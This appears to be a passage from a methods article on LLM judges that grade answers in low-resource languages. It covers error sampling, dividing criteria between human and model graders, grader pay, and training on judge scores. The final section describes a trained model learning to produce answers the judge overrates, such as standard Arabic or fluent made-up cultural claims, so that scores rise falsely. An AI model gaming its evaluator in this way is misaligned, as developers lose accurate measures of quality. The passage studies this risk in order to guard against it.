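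Suppose a main judge and a second judge grade the same 5,000 answers and agree on 4,500. People then grade 100 of the 500 disputed answers and find the main judge wrong on 45. They also grade 100 of the undisputed answers and find it wrong on 8. At those rates, the main judge made about 225 errors on the disputed answers and about 360 on the undisputed ones. Having people grade every disputed answer would fix the 225 errors but leave the other 360.

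*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* showed that real judges share errors. All five judges scored the Xichangana stories too generously, so a rule that flagged disagreement could easily have passed most of them without review. Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and models built specifically to make decisions made many of the same mistakes, and that passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

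Disputed answers also can't replace the random sample. In the example, a developer who had people grade only disputed answers would estimate the judge's error rate at 45%, when it is about 12%. Dorner and colleagues describe a related problem. If a judge declines to grade when its confidence is low, and does so more often for some models than for others, the comparison between models becomes biased. The solution is to sample both disputed and undisputed answers and weight each group by its size, as in the calculation above. People can then correct as many of the disputed answers as the budget allows.

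### Which criteria to leave to people

The squared correlation also helps to decide which criteria a judge can grade. The last column below shows what 100 human grades would be worth if the judge could grade an unlimited number of answers, using correlations from studies described earlier:

| Criterion | Judge | Correlation with people | Value of 100 human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, language quality | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 | 480 |
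| Moroccan expressions, correct translation supplied | Gemini-3.8-flash | 0.82 | 310 |
| Korean and Turkish idioms, meaning supplied | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 260 |
| Bashkir, grammar | LLM judges | 0.46 | 130 |
| Igbo, cultural truth | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 110 |
| Bashkir, correct use of the language | LLM judges | 0.16 | 100 |
| Korean and Turkish idioms, no meaning supplied | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 100 |

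The values are rough, and probably too high for a developer who is testing one model. Most are rank correlations, and most come from answers by several models, so part of the agreement comes from telling good models from bad ones.

Still, the differences are large enough to justify dividing the grading between people and models. People should grade whether dialect sounds natural, whether an account of a custom is true when nobody has supplied the facts, and whether a detail is missing or has the wrong connotation. A model judge can compare an answer with a supplied meaning, check whether it breaks off or ignores part of the prompt, and detect a reply that is plainly in the standard variety. Newer judges may be able to do more of the grading now left to people, and a fresh sample would show whether they can.

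Native speakers could also write down what each idiom means. Giving GPT-4o the meaning turned it from a useless judge into a fairly good one (see the two rows for idioms), and a developer can reuse the same meaning for every model. People should also check a sample of the answers that a judge rejects for not matching the reference, because some may be valid alternatives, as in the riddle study.

### Choosing, paying and documenting the graders

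Graders should know the dialect or custom in question, not just the wider language. According to the survey's checklist, researchers should record how they chose the graders, what languages and subjects the graders know, what they were paid and whether they had any conflict of interest. Pay affects quality as well as fairness, because a fixed fee per answer rewards speed, while an hourly wage gives graders time to think about an unfamiliar proverb or ask an older relative about it.

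With a fixed budget, it is usually better to have one person grade each answer than to have several people grade fewer answers. If the true quality of answers has variance a and an individual grader's random error has variance g, the average over n answers with k graders each has a variance of

(a + g/k) / n.

With T grades in total, n is T/k and the variance is (ka + g)/T, which is smallest when k is 1. For example, 600 answers graded once give a more precise average than 200 answers graded three times. But one strict grader could shift the result, so the answers should be divided at random among several people. They should also all grade a shared set of perhaps 50 answers to show how far they agree and whether anyone is unusually strict.

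Graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. The developer should keep the graded sample separate from any answers used to improve the judge's prompt. Arawjo compares breaking this rule to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, because a judge fitted to the sample will seem more accurate than it is. Arawjo's checklist adds the judge's exact version and prompt, the sampling method, ρ² for each condition, and the number of human grades the final result is equivalent to.

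### Training on the judge's scores

Subtracting 13 points from the weak judge's pass rate corrects the average, but it doesn't show which answers the judge wrongly passed. This matters when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores, because training rewards individual answers. If the judge gives standard Arabic higher scores, or passes fluent but made-up claims about Igbo customs, the model will learn to write more standard Arabic or more made-up claims, and its scores will wrongly show an improvement.

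Two earlier results show how this could happen. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave higher scores when Fanar started to write broken Moroccan Arabic, so training on those scores could have reinforced the fault. Li and de Wynter's Cornish English judge got worse when they trained it on model-labelled examples. The survey describes a similar risk for whole languages when researchers use models as judges before anyone has properly tested them in the language.

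A developer who trains a model on judge scores therefore needs people to grade the newly trained model's answers. Suppose the judge's average score rises by 6 points, but its error grows from +4 to +9 because the model has learned to write answers that the judge overrates. The real gain is 1 point, but a correction based on the old human grades would still show a gain of 6.
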